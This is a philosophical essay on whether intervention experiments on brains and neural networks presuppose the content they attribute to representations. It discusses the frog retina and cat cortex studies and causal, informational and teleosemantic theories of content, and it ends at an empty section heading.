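# Whether intervention experiments presuppose the content of the neural representations they identify

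## The question and the concepts it needs

Researchers often describe the internal states of brains and artificial neural networks as representations. They say, for example, that a cell in an animal's visual system represents an edge, or that a pattern of activity in an image classifier represents fur. Much of the evidence comes from intervention experiments, in which researchers change something in the world and record the internal state, or change the internal state and record what the system does next. Critics object that nobody can design such an experiment, or interpret its result, without already assuming what the state represents. Philosophical theories that explain what a thought is about by what causes it face a similar objection.

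### The frog experiment

*What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, a well-known study by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), shows how the objection arises. The team recorded impulses from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. Earlier physiologists had tested such fibres with small spots of light and sorted them by whether they fired when the spot appeared, disappeared, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that spots were a poor choice if the eye picks out patterns, so they set out to show the frog as many kinds of things as they could, including things it would eat or flee from and geometrical figures. The frog faced a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across, and the team moved small objects over its inner surface with a magnet held outside.

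They found four main groups of fibres. Fibres in one group, which they called net convexity detectors, fired when a small dark object entered the fibre's receptive field (the part of the view that affects it), and usually kept firing if the object stopped there. Straight edges had no effect. A dark square eight degrees wide produced no response when it moved through the field side first, but a good one when it moved corner first. Objects lighter than the background produced almost no response. The team also waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers through the field and got no response, but when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, they got an excellent one. When they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together, the fibre did not respond.

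Lettvin and colleagues admitted that they were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", but the recordings they printed show responses to plain black shapes, not insects. The experiment could show that the fibres represent flies, but it could equally show that they represent food or small dark moving things. It may also show only that the fibres respond to the stimuli the team used, and nothing about representation.

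Philosophers have argued over a similar case for decades, usually about the state that triggers the frog's tongue strike rather than a fibre in the optic nerve. According to Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, they have at various times proposed all three contents: fly, frog food, and small dark moving thing. More trials would narrow down what makes the fibre fire, but no list of causes settles whether firing at a black disc is a mistake. It is a mistake if the firing represents a fly or food, but accurate if the firing represents a small dark moving thing.

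### Vehicles, content and error

A vehicle is the physical state or structure that does the representing, such as the firing of a convexity fibre, and its content is what it represents. Egan explains that content comes with a condition of accuracy, so a state with content can be right or wrong about how things are. If an artificial network represents anything, it has vehicles too. A common candidate is a direction in activation space, whose coordinates are the activity levels of the units in one layer.

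The literature on artificial networks often blurs this distinction by using "feature" for both sides of it. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* quotes influential papers in which a feature is sometimes a part of the network and sometimes a property of the picture, such as a dog's snout. Even when "feature" refers to something internal, it can mean several things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, elements of a learned dictionary and parts of circuits among them. Using two terms is safer. A worldly feature is a property of the environment or the input that an experimenter can vary, such as the size of a dot. A latent is an internal direction or unit that an interpretability method picks out in a network.

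A vehicle tracks a feature of the world when it varies with that feature. Tracking is common and easy to demonstrate, but it is weaker than representing. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a permissive standard, widespread in machine learning, on which an internal state represents anything it carries information about. By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement, and a cell in the visual cortex that responds to edges simultaneously represents an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a bit of texture.

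The permissive standard also provides no way to count a representation as wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and then reaches left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is. But the visual state depends on the object's position as closely as it did before, so a measure of dependence gives no reason to call it wrong. Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes. Causal theories have trouble accounting for this capacity. If dogs cause a state and foxes sometimes cause it too, these theories must explain why the state means "dog" and not "dog or fox" (the disjunction problem).

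### Two kinds of intervention

A worldly intervention is a change to the environment or the input, made to see how a vehicle responds. The last two photograph trials, for example, used the same object and the same photograph in about the same position. The object moved against its background in one trial but not in the other, and the fibre's response changed with this movement.

An internal intervention is a change to the vehicle itself, made to see how later processing and behaviour respond. Ewert describes one in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*. Electrically stimulating a toad's optic tectum, the midbrain region that receives signals from the eye, makes the toad perform its prey-catching movements as if it had seen prey. In an artificial network, a researcher can scale a direction and add it back to the activations,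 which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions among the field's simple tools.

Work on zebrafish larvae suggests caution about concluding from the toad result that the stimulated cells represent prey. In *Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour*, Antinucci, Folgueira and Bianco (2019) used light to activate single neurons in the pretectum, just in front of the tectum, and the larvae began to hunt with no prey present. But that region contained many cells that became active when a hunt began and barely responded to prey-like spots. The team concluded that the stimulated neurons command the hunt, at a stage after the fish has perceived its prey. Behaviour that looks like a response to prey can therefore start from a state whose content, if it has any, is closer to a command to hunt than to a report that prey is present.

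Partly for this reason, many neuroscientists ask for both kinds of evidence. *Representation biases* (2025) describes their working rule, which counts a pattern of activity as a representation if researchers can reliably decode the expected information from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour in the expected way. This rule is stricter than tracking alone, but to apply either condition, researchers need some basis for their expectation about what the pattern represents.

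### Two questions and two kinds of circle

Whether that is a problem depends on which of two questions the researcher is trying to answer. The determination question is "What gives a vehicle its content?" The identification question is "How can an investigator find out what that content is?"

The philosopher David Lewis drew this distinction clearly in his 1974 paper *Radical Interpretation*. He imagined having all the physical facts about a man called Karl and set out to derive Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from them. He was asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how someone could find out about Karl in real life.

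The two questions can have different answers. People could recognise water long before anyone knew what water is. Conversely, W. V. Quine held that nothing settles which object a speaker's word "rabbit" refers to, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this was not a claim about how hard it is to know. If Quine was right, there is no single answer for an investigator to find, even with perfect evidence.

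Circularity is a different kind of fault in each case. An answer to the determination question is supposed to be an explanation. Suppose someone says that the frog's state means "fly" because it stands in the right causal relation to flies, and then defines the right relation as the one a state has to whatever it is about. This may be true, but it explains nothing. Causal theorists accept this constraint and try to explain content without using the notion of content or any related notion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports that their attempts to separate the causes that fix content from those that do not repeatedly risk relying on such notions.

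(A neighbouring worry is about how any physical system comes to represent in the first place. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the major theories answer with concepts that apply only to systems that already represent. Wu treats this as a separate problem from the determination question, which takes it for granted that a state represents something and asks why it represents this thing in particular.)

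An investigator working on the identification question is under no such ban, and may begin with a guess about content, stated in the vocabulary of content, and design an experiment around it. The experiment is faulty if the guess cannot fail the test. Suppose an experimenter believes that a fibre represents flies, shows the frog only flies, and attributes every silence to the frog's inattention. No result could count against the belief. A circle is vicious when dependence on the conclusion removes a test's power to fail or a theory's power to explain, and benign when it leaves that power intact. Lettvin and colleagues may well have had insects in mind when they cut out a fly-sized object, but the fibre could have ignored it, or fired when they waved the photograph.

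A test can also be capable of refuting one claim but not another. The photograph trials could have refuted the claim that the fibre responds to small objects moving against their background, but they could not have distinguished "fly" from "food", since both descriptions predict the same impulses in every trial.

### The charge

With these terms in place, the objection to intervention experiments fits into three lines:

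1. To vary what a vehicle tracks, an experimenter must select a worldly feature.
2. The selection is justified only if the vehicle concerns that feature.
3. So the method assumes the content it is meant to discover.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Lettvin and colleagues considered measuring how each fibre varies with every property of a changing pattern of light, but gave up the idea because there are far too many properties. They reckoned that studying curvature alone would have meant trying at least all configurations of three spots moving in a large variety of ways. The choice of properties to test also affects the answer. Their contrast detectors, another of the four groups, fire at sharp edges. When the light came on over a scene that contained an edge, these fibres behaved exactly like the "ON" fibres of the earlier experiments. A researcher equipped only with a lamp could have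 concluded that the fibres detect the onset of light, where Lettvin and colleagues concluded that they detect edges. They compared the problem to learning the code of a man who reports clouds to a weather station. Anyone who tries to learn it by flashing lights at him will fail.

The second premise is the contested one, though it has some support. Lettvin and colleagues included edible things because they took the purpose of a frog's vision to be finding food and avoiding predators, which sounds like a judgement about what the frog's visual states are about. Baker and colleagues similarly observe that researchers have to assume which information is relevant when they train a linear decoder, a standard tool for estimating a property of the stimulus from a weighted sum of neural activity. Egan goes further, holding that the theorist's purposes help to settle the content. "Fly" suits an account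 of the frog's place in its environment, while "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual mechanisms work.

On the other side, anyone can watch what a frog eats without holding a view about what any fibre in its optic nerve represents. Experimenters also vary features that they expect to be irrelevant. Lettvin and colleagues had good reason to dim the lamp about 300-fold to check that the convexity detectors kept responding, even though, on their account, those fibres have nothing to do with the level of light. A defender of the premise can reply that such a control makes sense only once the experimenter has some other feature in mind.

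The same dispute arises over artificial networks. One approach relies on causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on a network and on a simpler model of it have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that a state inside the network can take its content from the part of the model it matches, provided that one can already assign content to the model's inputs and outputs. This approach therefore assumes some content before it assigns any to the network's internal states. That leaves open whether the assumed content is the same content that the researcher wanted to discover.

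The inference from an experiment to a statement of content has several steps, and the charge that it presupposes content could be right about one step and wrong about the next. A researcher first chooses which worldly features to vary. When intervening, the researcher has to decide what counts as changing that feature rather than something that accompanies it. The researcher then aligns internal states with the variables of a hypothesis about how the system operates, for instance by pairing "small object present" with the firing of one group of fibres. After that, the researcher needs evidence that the system uses the state and that the state can be wrong. Such evidence can undermine an attractive account. Ewert found that certain cells in the toad's tectum match the animal's selectivity for prey, while the cells of its retina do not. The last step is to name the content. Lettvin and colleagues'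 rule was to find the quality that excites a fibre most and name the fibre after it. They arrived at "convexity" by this rule, although they still wanted to say "bug".

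## How causal theories of content run into circularity

Lettvin and colleagues had to choose which of the many causes of a fibre's activity to name it after. Philosophers who explain content by causes face a similar choice, but they may not use the notion of content to make it. In *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, Fodor (1984) expresses this rule as the requirement that "R represents S" be true if and only if some condition C holds, where C is described without words for meaning, truth, belief, intention or anything similar.

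Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper set much of the agenda, gave an example that shows why causation looked like a promising way to explain content. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy. It is a photograph of Judy, not Trudy, because Judy was causally involved, in the right way, in producing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories, most later work has tried to say what "the right way" is.

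### The simple theory and its two problems

According to the simple causal theory, a state means "dog" because dogs cause it. Only dogs should determine its content, but other things cause the state too. The encyclopedia lists foxes in poor light, a dose of LSD, a well-placed electrode and the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?"

Fodor argues that the simple theory cannot solve this disjunction problem. Suppose dogs cause state R, and foxes at dusk sometimes cause it too. R then correlates better with "dog or fox" than with "dog" alone. If content follows correlation, R means "dog or fox", and an animal that goes into R in front of a fox has made no mistake. The same reasoning applies to any alleged error, because whatever caused it becomes part of what the state means. Dismissing the fox as an unreliable cause does not help, because we can make any such cause reliable by describing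 the circumstances in enough detail (Cummins 1989, *Covariance II*, in *Meaning and Mental Representation*).

The second problem concerns distance. A dog affects the brain through the light it reflects and the image this light forms on the retina, so a causal theory must explain why the state means "dog" and not "doglike retinal image". Fred Dretske discussed a parallel case in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. Someone presses a button, a doorbell rings, and a listener's eardrum vibrates, yet the listener hears the bell and not the button or the eardrum. *Hearing eardrums, a problem for informational semantics?*, a blog post about the book, quotes Dretske's argument for excluding the button. If a short circuit makes the bell ring by itself, the listener's experience still carries information about the bell but not about the button.

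The eardrum is harder to exclude, because the listener gets information about the bell only through it. Dretske appealed to perceptual constancy. An object keeps looking the same size and shape while its retinal image changes a great deal, so the experience follows the object and not any particular image. The philosopher Dan Ryder, commenting on the post, objects that the experience follows the whole set of images ("image 1 or image 2 or image 3", and so on) at least as closely. A rule against disjunctive contents would exclude the set, but it would also exclude "jade", which covers two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A theorist who bans disjunctions for "dog" but permits them for "jade" needs a reason that doesn't rely on what the two concepts mean.

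Dretske later added that an animal keeps learning new signs of the same thing. Because the list of signs changes, if the state has one constant function, that function must be to indicate the thing itself. Ryder doubts that the function stays constant, since a state can keep serving the same need while the information it has the function of carrying changes.

### Normal conditions

Stampe proposed that a state represents only what causes it under normal conditions. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so the number of rings represents its age, and if a drought prevents a ring from forming, the number misrepresents the age. Similarly, a state that represents dogs would not also represent foxes at dusk or LSD, because these cause it only under abnormal conditions.

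It is hard to say what "normal" means here without assuming what a brain state represents. Darkness is abnormal for seeing dogs but normal for seeing stars, so anyone who calls it abnormal for a certain brain state seems to have already decided what sort of thing the state is about. Fodor makes a similar point with a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature, so it tracks either one when the other is held fixed. Nothing about the coin makes one temperature the thing represented and the other a background condition.

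Even an agreed list of normal conditions would not settle what something represents when conditions are abnormal. Suppose burrowing insects, rather than the seasons, produced some of a tree's rings. Under normal conditions, those rings would have represented the tree's age. It does not follow that they now misrepresent its age, because they might equally represent the insect damage.

Fodor thought that both difficulties disappear where a thing has a function. A thermometer is for measuring air temperature, so when its vacuum leaks, it gives a wrong reading of the temperature rather than a right reading of something else. Thermometers get their function from people's intentions, which a causal theorist cannot rely on, but Fodor held that some functions are natural and intended by nobody. He accepted the odd consequence that a belief cannot be false if the mechanisms that produce it are working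 as they should in normal circumstances.

Cummins, in *Covariance I*, finds it implausible that misrepresentation always requires a malfunction. People looking into an Ames room, whose distorted shape looks square from one spot, misjudge the heights of the people inside even though their visual systems are working properly. A causal theorist therefore has to require ideal circumstances as well as working mechanisms, and Cummins argues that this makes the theory circular. To enter the state that represents dogs when and only when a dog is there, a system needs to know a lot about how dogs look. On the computational theories of mind that Cummins examines, this knowledge consists of further representations with the right contents, so the conditions that are supposed to fix content already include having it.

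Fodor replied, in a passage quoted in *Covariance II*, that the theory requires only that the correlation between dogs and the state exists, however the mechanism achieves it. He thought we could pick out the mechanism in neutral terms, for instance as whatever produced the state on some occasion when a dog caused it. Cummins compares this with defining caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, as the stuff that increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, a definition that identifies something but does not explain it.

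Cummins is right that a causal theory can avoid semantic words and still be circular. But it is circular only if every representation depends on stored knowledge. If a few simple states, perhaps for edges or movement, came to track things without such knowledge, a theorist could explain their contents first and then use them to explain the contents of other states.

### Channel conditions and the learning period

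Dretske's theory starts from information. In the definition given by Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows about the source. The probability has to be 1 because with any lower threshold information could vanish along a chain. Two links that are each 91 per cent reliable can make a chain that is less than 90 per cent reliable, although neither link has lost the message.

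Dretske's definition of information looks circular because k stands for what the receiver already knows, and he goes on to define knowledge in terms of information. He answers that the definition can be applied again to the signals that supplied this earlier knowledge, until no k is left.

The requirement of certainty raises another problem. A voltmeter's spring might weaken, and then the pointer would not guarantee anything about the voltage. Dretske treats the spring as a channel condition, something stable enough to take as fixed, and sets the probability of its failing at 0. But what counts as fixed can depend on which message the pointer is taken to carry. An engineer reading the voltage assumes the spring is sound, but a repairer can apply a known voltage to test the spring, in which case the same pointer carries information about the spring.

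Dretske admits "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in the choice of channel conditions. He does not regard this as an objection, because he finds the same element in our ordinary concept of knowledge. This is a fair defence of a theory of knowledge, but it is weaker for a theory of content, because the purposes that settle what to hold fixed have contents of their own. His requirement that the conditions really be stable is easier to defend. Springs stay much the same from one reading to the next while voltages change, and this physical fact does not depend on anyone's purposes. But the requirement does not settle what to hold fixed in a case like Fodor's coin, where both quantities vary.

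Information in this sense cannot be false, so Dretske uses learning to explain error. A child sees birds and other things, with feedback from a teacher, until some state in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. This training fixes the state's content, so if an aeroplane sets off the state afterwards, the child has a false belief.

Fodor argues that an aeroplane flying past during the training would presumably have set off the state too. In that case the training established a connection with "bird or aeroplane", and the child's later response is correct. One could answer that the teacher would have corrected the child. But then the teacher's intention to teach "bird" determines the content, and intentions are among the things the theory is meant to explain.

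Dretske has a good answer to a related puzzle: why a child trained on water acquires the concept of water and not of oxygen, even though every sample of water contains oxygen atoms. Rust and air also contain oxygen, but the child does not respond to them, so testing the child with either would show that the concept is not of oxygen. This answer works when the child does not respond to the rival property, so it does not help with Fodor's case, in which the child does respond to aeroplanes.

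A better repair replaces the teacher with the consequences of behaviour, since an animal can learn from being bitten without anyone intending it to learn. Dretske moved toward this view in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), where a state gets its function through a kind of learning by reward. What a state represents then depends on its function.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory (1987, 1990) does without normal conditions, teachers and functions. In the encyclopedia's version, a state X means "dog" if three conditions hold:

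1. It is a law that dogs cause X.
2. Anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause X even if the other things did not.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not a matter of which connection came first.

The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which salivated at a bell only because food had made them salivate before, even though salivation does not mean "food". Fodor also had to allow for states about things that do not exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) explains, no bunyip (a creature of Australian legend) has ever caused anything, so he stated the theory in terms of laws connecting properties rather than actual causes.

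The asymmetric dependence theory responds to the disjunction problem by proposing that foxes cause X only because they look like dogs. The connection between foxes and X would then depend on the connection between dogs and X, but not the reverse. We can test for this asymmetry by imagining each connection broken and considering whether the other would survive.

| What changes | Do dogs still cause X? | Do foxes still cause X? |
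|---|---|---|
| Doglike looks no longer cause X | No | No |
| Foxes no longer look like dogs | Yes | No |
| Dogs no longer look the way they do now | No | Yes |

The first change breaks the dog connection and the fox connection with it. The second breaks only the fox connection. The fox connection therefore depends on the dog connection but not the reverse, which is the asymmetry Fodor needs for X to mean "dog". But if a disease changed how dogs look, foxes would still cause X but dogs would not. Cummins, who works through the same possibilities with mice and shrews, concludes that the theory succeeds only if we break the two connections in different ways. It would be circular to ignore the disease on the ground that X means "dog". A defender could stipulate which changes count. Cummins admits he has no decisive rebuttal to this, but he objects that a definition tailored so closely to the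 desired result no longer explains anything.

The theory also has trouble explaining why X means dogs rather than a closer cause, such as a retinal image. If dogs caused X through a single kind of retinal image, breaking the connection between the image and X would also break the connection between dogs and X, but breaking the dog connection would leave the image connection intact. X would then mean the image. If dogs cause X through many kinds of image, there may be no basic connection at all, since each can fail while the others keep working.

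The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the charge of circularity over why everything else would depend on dogs in this way. An electrode can presumably set off the relevant neurons whether or not dogs can. The question about Fido does seem to depend on dogs, but the natural explanation is that people understand the question and know that it concerns dogs, and this explanation appeals to meaning. Fodor's reply about mechanisms applies here too, since the theory requires only that the dependence exists. The reply is convincing for foxes, because their resemblance to dogs explains the dependence without appealing to meaning, but nobody has a comparable explanation for the question about Fido.

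### The most effective cause

Robert Rupert's best test theory (1999) covers only simple mental terms for natural kinds, such as dogs or water. It holds that a term refers to the kind whose members have triggered it in the largest share of the subject's actual encounters with them. In the encyclopedia's example, one kind triggers a term in four of six encounters, a second in three of three and a third in one of four. The term refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more often.

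On this theory, foxes do not become part of the meaning of "dog", because most of the foxes a person meets do not trigger the term. Foxes at dusk may trigger it every time, but "fox at dusk" is not a natural kind. Biologists and chemists can work out which kinds are natural without knowing what anyone's brain states mean, although Rupert's restriction to natural kinds may seem designed to get this answer. The theory has one explicitly intentional clause, which says that it applies only if the subject has no intentions that fix what the term refers to. The clause only excludes some cases, but those intentions would need their own explanation.

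A more serious difficulty is that the theory can assign a term the wrong referent. A child may often hear "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" and rarely meet a pig. If the question triggers the child's term "pig" more efficiently than pigs do, then on the theory the term refers to the question.

Marius Usher (2001) and Chris Eliasmith proposed measuring the statistical dependence between a state and its possible causes. One measure of dependence is mutual information, the average amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the cause. According to Eliasmith's statistical dependence hypothesis, a neural state gets its content from the causes it depends on most strongly across all stimulus conditions. He also uses this hypothesis to criticise how neuroscientists choose their stimuli.

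Suppose an animal meets 40 dogs, 20 foxes and 40 other things. A state in its brain occurs for 36 of the dogs, for the four foxes it meets at dusk, and for nothing else. The state has about 0.57 bits of mutual information with the division between dogs and everything else, but only 0.42 bits with the division between dogs or foxes and everything else, because the state doesn't occur for most foxes. Mutual information therefore favours "dog" over "dog or fox" as the state's content, which means the animal is wrong about the foxes at dusk. But "dog, or fox at dusk" scores higher than either, at 0.78 bits.

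The measure therefore needs a list of permitted classes, and it would be circular to exclude the last class because the state does not mean it. Rupert's restriction to natural kinds would exclude it without circularity. Averaging over all stimulus conditions also limits a theorist's freedom to pick convenient ones, but it leaves open how often each condition should occur in the average, and changing those frequencies can change which class the measure selects.

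Any theory of this type also has trouble explaining why a state represents a distant object rather than something closer in the causal chain. If dogs affect the state only through the retinal image, the state must depend on the full image at least as strongly as it does on dogs. A theorist can, without circularity, add a rule that excludes everything inside the nervous system, but the light between the dog and the eye would still be a candidate for what the state represents.

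### Functions

Teleosemantics derives a state's content from its function, which may come from evolution, learning or, in an artificial network, perhaps training. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Karen Neander's work, the central idea is to derive the difference between correct and incorrect representation from the distinction biologists already draw between normal functioning and malfunction.

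The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the approach with a population of rabbits. Some inherit neurons that fire in the presence of dogs and make them freeze. Dogs find fewer of these rabbits, so the rabbits leave more offspring and the neurons spread. This explanation doesn't refer to content. However, the neurons also fire at things that merely look like dogs, so it is unclear whether evolution selected them for detecting dogs or for detecting doglike things. Ruth Millikan and Neander reply that dogs eat rabbits and lookalikes do not, so dogs explain why the neurons spread. Nicholas Agar objects that the best explanation would then mention predators of a certain type, not dogs.

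The frog presents the same difficulty, since all three contents proposed for its state fit the history of frogs that snapped at passing flies and ate them. Millikan and Neander both rely on evolution, but Millikan favours food and Neander favours the small dark moving thing. They can argue without circularity as long as they argue over which biological explanation is better and not over what the frog's state represents.

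Millikan has the most developed way of choosing a signal's content. In Cummins's summary, the content is the basic factor in the cases where the mechanisms that respond to the signal succeed, with success defined as the kind of result that led to those mechanisms being copied. Honeybees that watch a dance fly in the direction it indicates and, when all goes well, find flowers. But they also need daylight and an absence of predators, so Millikan has to explain why the dance means "flowers that way" and not "no predators that way".

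Cummins explains the notion of a basic factor with a pendulum. Its period is T = 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g the strength of gravity. We can start from length and gravity and add the effects of friction afterwards. We cannot start from friction and add length afterwards, because a pendulum cannot swing in a way that doesn't depend on its length. Similarly, many bees must have met no predators but also found no flowers, and their flights did not help the mechanism to spread. Choosing the basic factor this way uses no semantic notion.

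Dretske discussed a harder case for the approach in 1986. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the bacteria swim along the field and downwards, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A southern bacterium moved to the North Atlantic swims up and dies. Either its magnet misrepresented the direction of safe water, or the magnet correctly represented the direction of the field. On Millikan's theory, the magnet represents the direction of safe water, because reaching safe water explains why the mechanism survived.

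Dretske thought that such a simple organism gives no grounds for choosing one content over another. He imagined a more complex one with a temperature sensor as well as a magnet, and an internal state that responds to both. He argued that this state would indicate oxygen-free water, because it does not reliably indicate either the magnetic field or the temperature. Cummins replies that this argument does not depend on the notion of function. Dretske rejects the field and the temperature because the state would not covary with them under optimal conditions, and the notion of optimal conditions raises all the same problems as that of normal conditions.

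Cummins's main objection to Millikan is that an exact physical duplicate of a person would have no evolutionary history, so its states would have no content on her theory, whereas a computational theory treats the two as mentally alike. A separate argument, which bears on circularity, concerns the order of explanation. Researchers work out what a bee dance indicates by watching where the bees go, and only then reconstruct how the dance evolved. Millikan can accept this, since it concerns how people identify content and not what determines it. Cummins maintains that content also comes first in explanation, because we cannot say what a cognitive mechanism contributes to survival without saying what it represents. This seems wrong for bees, since we can explain how the dance helps them survive by describing only flights, flowers and honey. It is more plausible for human reasoning, for which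 nobody has a comparable explanation.

### The form of the circle

According to the encyclopedia, no approach has won general agreement. Its verdict that causal theories keep threatening to "smuggle in semantic elements" fits the teacher in Dretske's theory very well. It also fits normal conditions whenever nobody can say what makes them normal except that they suit the intended content. It fits Rupert and Millikan less well. The encyclopedia's discussion of Rupert identifies some doubtful answers but no hidden appeal to meaning, and Millikan's histories contain no content until someone interprets them. Their theories risk assigning the wrong content or failing to decide between several candidates, but they become circular only if someone uses the intended content to correct the result.

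Philosophers disagree about how bad this record is. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* recounts a conversation with three philosophers linked to Rutgers University who thought the whole programme had failed, partly because nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post's author thought it had made important progress.

Where a theory is circular, the reasoning has the following form:

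1. A vehicle has several causes, and each would give it a different content.
2. The theorist selects one of them and treats the rest as background, intermediaries or sources of error.
3. The only justification for the selection is that the vehicle's content concerns the selected cause.

We can test whether a theory has this form by deleting every mention of what the vehicle represents and checking whether any reason for the selection remains. Rupert's preference for natural kinds still provides a reason, even though it may give the wrong content for a child's "pig". The teacher's intention to teach "bird" provides one only if someone can first explain, without using the notion of content, what makes it an intention about birds.

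## Choosing which features of the world to vary

Fodor and Dretske could not use content to choose among a state's causes, but an experimenter may start with a guess about the state's content. This guess first affects the experiment when the experimenter chooses which features of the world to vary. If that choice determines the result in advance, the experiment is circular from the first step.

### A tuning experiment

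After meeting with Stephen Kuffler in early 1958 (Hubel 1981, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*), David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They began with Kuffler's stimuli, circular spots of light and dark, but the cells did not respond, according to *The life of the cortical column*. They had been studying one cell for several hours when it began to fire rapidly as they changed a glass slide. They retraced their steps and found that the cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge rather than to the spot on the slide (The Scientist, *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light*).

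Hubel and Wiesel then studied how such cells respond to bars of different sizes and at different angles. Most later studies that record from single cells in the cortex have followed their method, which Eliasmith (2005), in *A New Perspective on Representational Problems*, sets out roughly as follows:

1. Find a neuron with the electrode and map its receptive field.
2. Find the colour and other non-shape properties to which it responds best, and give every stimulus those properties.
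3. Present a fixed set of shapes, such as crosses, bars, spirals and striped gratings, over many trials.
4. For each stimulus s, record how often each response r occurs. This gives an estimate of p(r | s), the probability of the response given the stimulus.
5. Name the neuron after the stimuli, or the property of the stimuli, that most affect its response.

Plotting a cell's average response against one property of the stimulus gives a tuning curve. If a cell fires 30 times a second for a bar at 45 degrees and five times a second for a horizontal or vertical one, its tuning curve peaks near 45 degrees, and researchers call that angle the cell's preferred orientation.

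Before collecting any of these data, the researcher chooses which shapes to show and which other properties to hold constant. A tuning curve for orientation can't show that the cell would have responded better to something outside the set. But a poor set doesn't necessarily produce a false answer. Hubel and Wiesel's first set contained only spots, and they did not conclude that the cells represented spots. Because the cells were silent, they inferred that something was wrong with their stimuli, and an accident then led them to a better one.

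### The observer's and the animal's perspective

Eliasmith objects to the last step. Suppose a neuron in a monkey's brain fires strongly when an experimenter shows a face turned 45 degrees from the centre, and the experimenter reports that the neuron represents a face at 45 degrees. The experimenter knows the angle from the picture, but the monkey's brain has only the firing to go on. Eliasmith calls the experimenter's standpoint the observer's perspective. It draws on information from both the animal's senses and the observer's own, while the animal's perspective is limited to information from its own senses.

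He proposes that researchers estimate p(s | r), the probability of each stimulus given the response, as well as p(r | s). An animal has to solve the same problem when it uses its neurons to work out what is in front of it. In the monkey's case, the lighting or a partly hidden face might have produced a firing rate more typical of faces at 50 degrees. The content would then be that there is a face at 50 degrees, which would be wrong by five degrees. This improves on the experimenter's report by allowing a response to be mistaken, which is impossible if its content is always the stimulus that the experimenter presented.

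The two probabilities are connected by Bayes' rule:

p(s | r) = p(r | s) p(s) / p(r)

The term p(s) is how often the stimulus occurs, and it can greatly change how likely the stimulus is to be present when a cell fires. Imagine a cell that fires for 80 per cent of faces and 10 per cent of other objects. If half the things the animal sees are faces, a face is present on 89 per cent of the occasions when the cell fires. If only one thing in 20 is a face, the figure drops to 30 per cent, although the cell responds just as before. Eliasmith accepts that a researcher has to estimate p(s) and recommends using the frequencies that occur in nature.

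Eliasmith's main example is H1, a neuron in the blowfly's visual system that responds to movement. Researchers tethered a fly, recorded from the neuron for a long time and estimated how often each velocity occurred together with each number of impulses. Predicting the impulses from the velocity gave an S-shaped curve, while estimating the velocity from the impulses gave something close to a straight line. He counts this simplicity in favour of the animal's perspective. The result is suggestive, but the shape of the second curve depends partly on how often each velocity occurred.

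A researcher who takes the animal's perspective still has to choose a set of stimuli. Both probabilities come from the joint probability of s and r, and the researcher has to decide what s is before estimating either. The blowfly researchers chose velocity. If they had chosen brightness, the same method would have given the most likely brightness for each number of impulses. Eliasmith comes close to this difficulty when he discusses lights that flash in quick succession and seem to move. He holds that H1 misrepresents them as moving, but he also acknowledges that someone has to justify treating "velocities" and "nearby flashes" as separate sets of causes. His method can correct the value an experimenter assigns on a scale, such as 50 degrees in place of 45, but the experimenter still has to choose the scale.

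Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, makes a broader objection. Neuroscientists often say that neurons "encode" a property of the stimulus, and Brette argues that such codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. Someone can work out an object's speed from a count of impulses only if they have a table that pairs counts with speeds, and the experimenter could make that table only by knowing the speeds.

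Brette adds that the code depends on details of the experiment that are not in the count. For example, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) write in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* that changing a picture's contrast changes the height of an orientation-tuned cell's tuning curve but not the position of its peak. The same count could therefore come from a faint bar at the preferred angle or a bold bar at another angle. An experimenter who has fixed the contrast can tell these apart, but this cell's impulses alone don't give a receiving neuron enough information to do so. Pohl and colleagues also describe evidence that researchers can decode orientation from whole populations of cells regardless of contrast.

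Brette's point about known meaning is strongest against theories of how the brain works, because the brain has no access to the experimenter's table. Brette concludes that perceptual systems must instead build information from relations between sensory signals and actions. The point is weaker against the experiment itself. The experimenter has to know the angle of the bar on the screen, which anyone can measure with a protractor without having any view about what the cell represents.

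### Ripeness and colour

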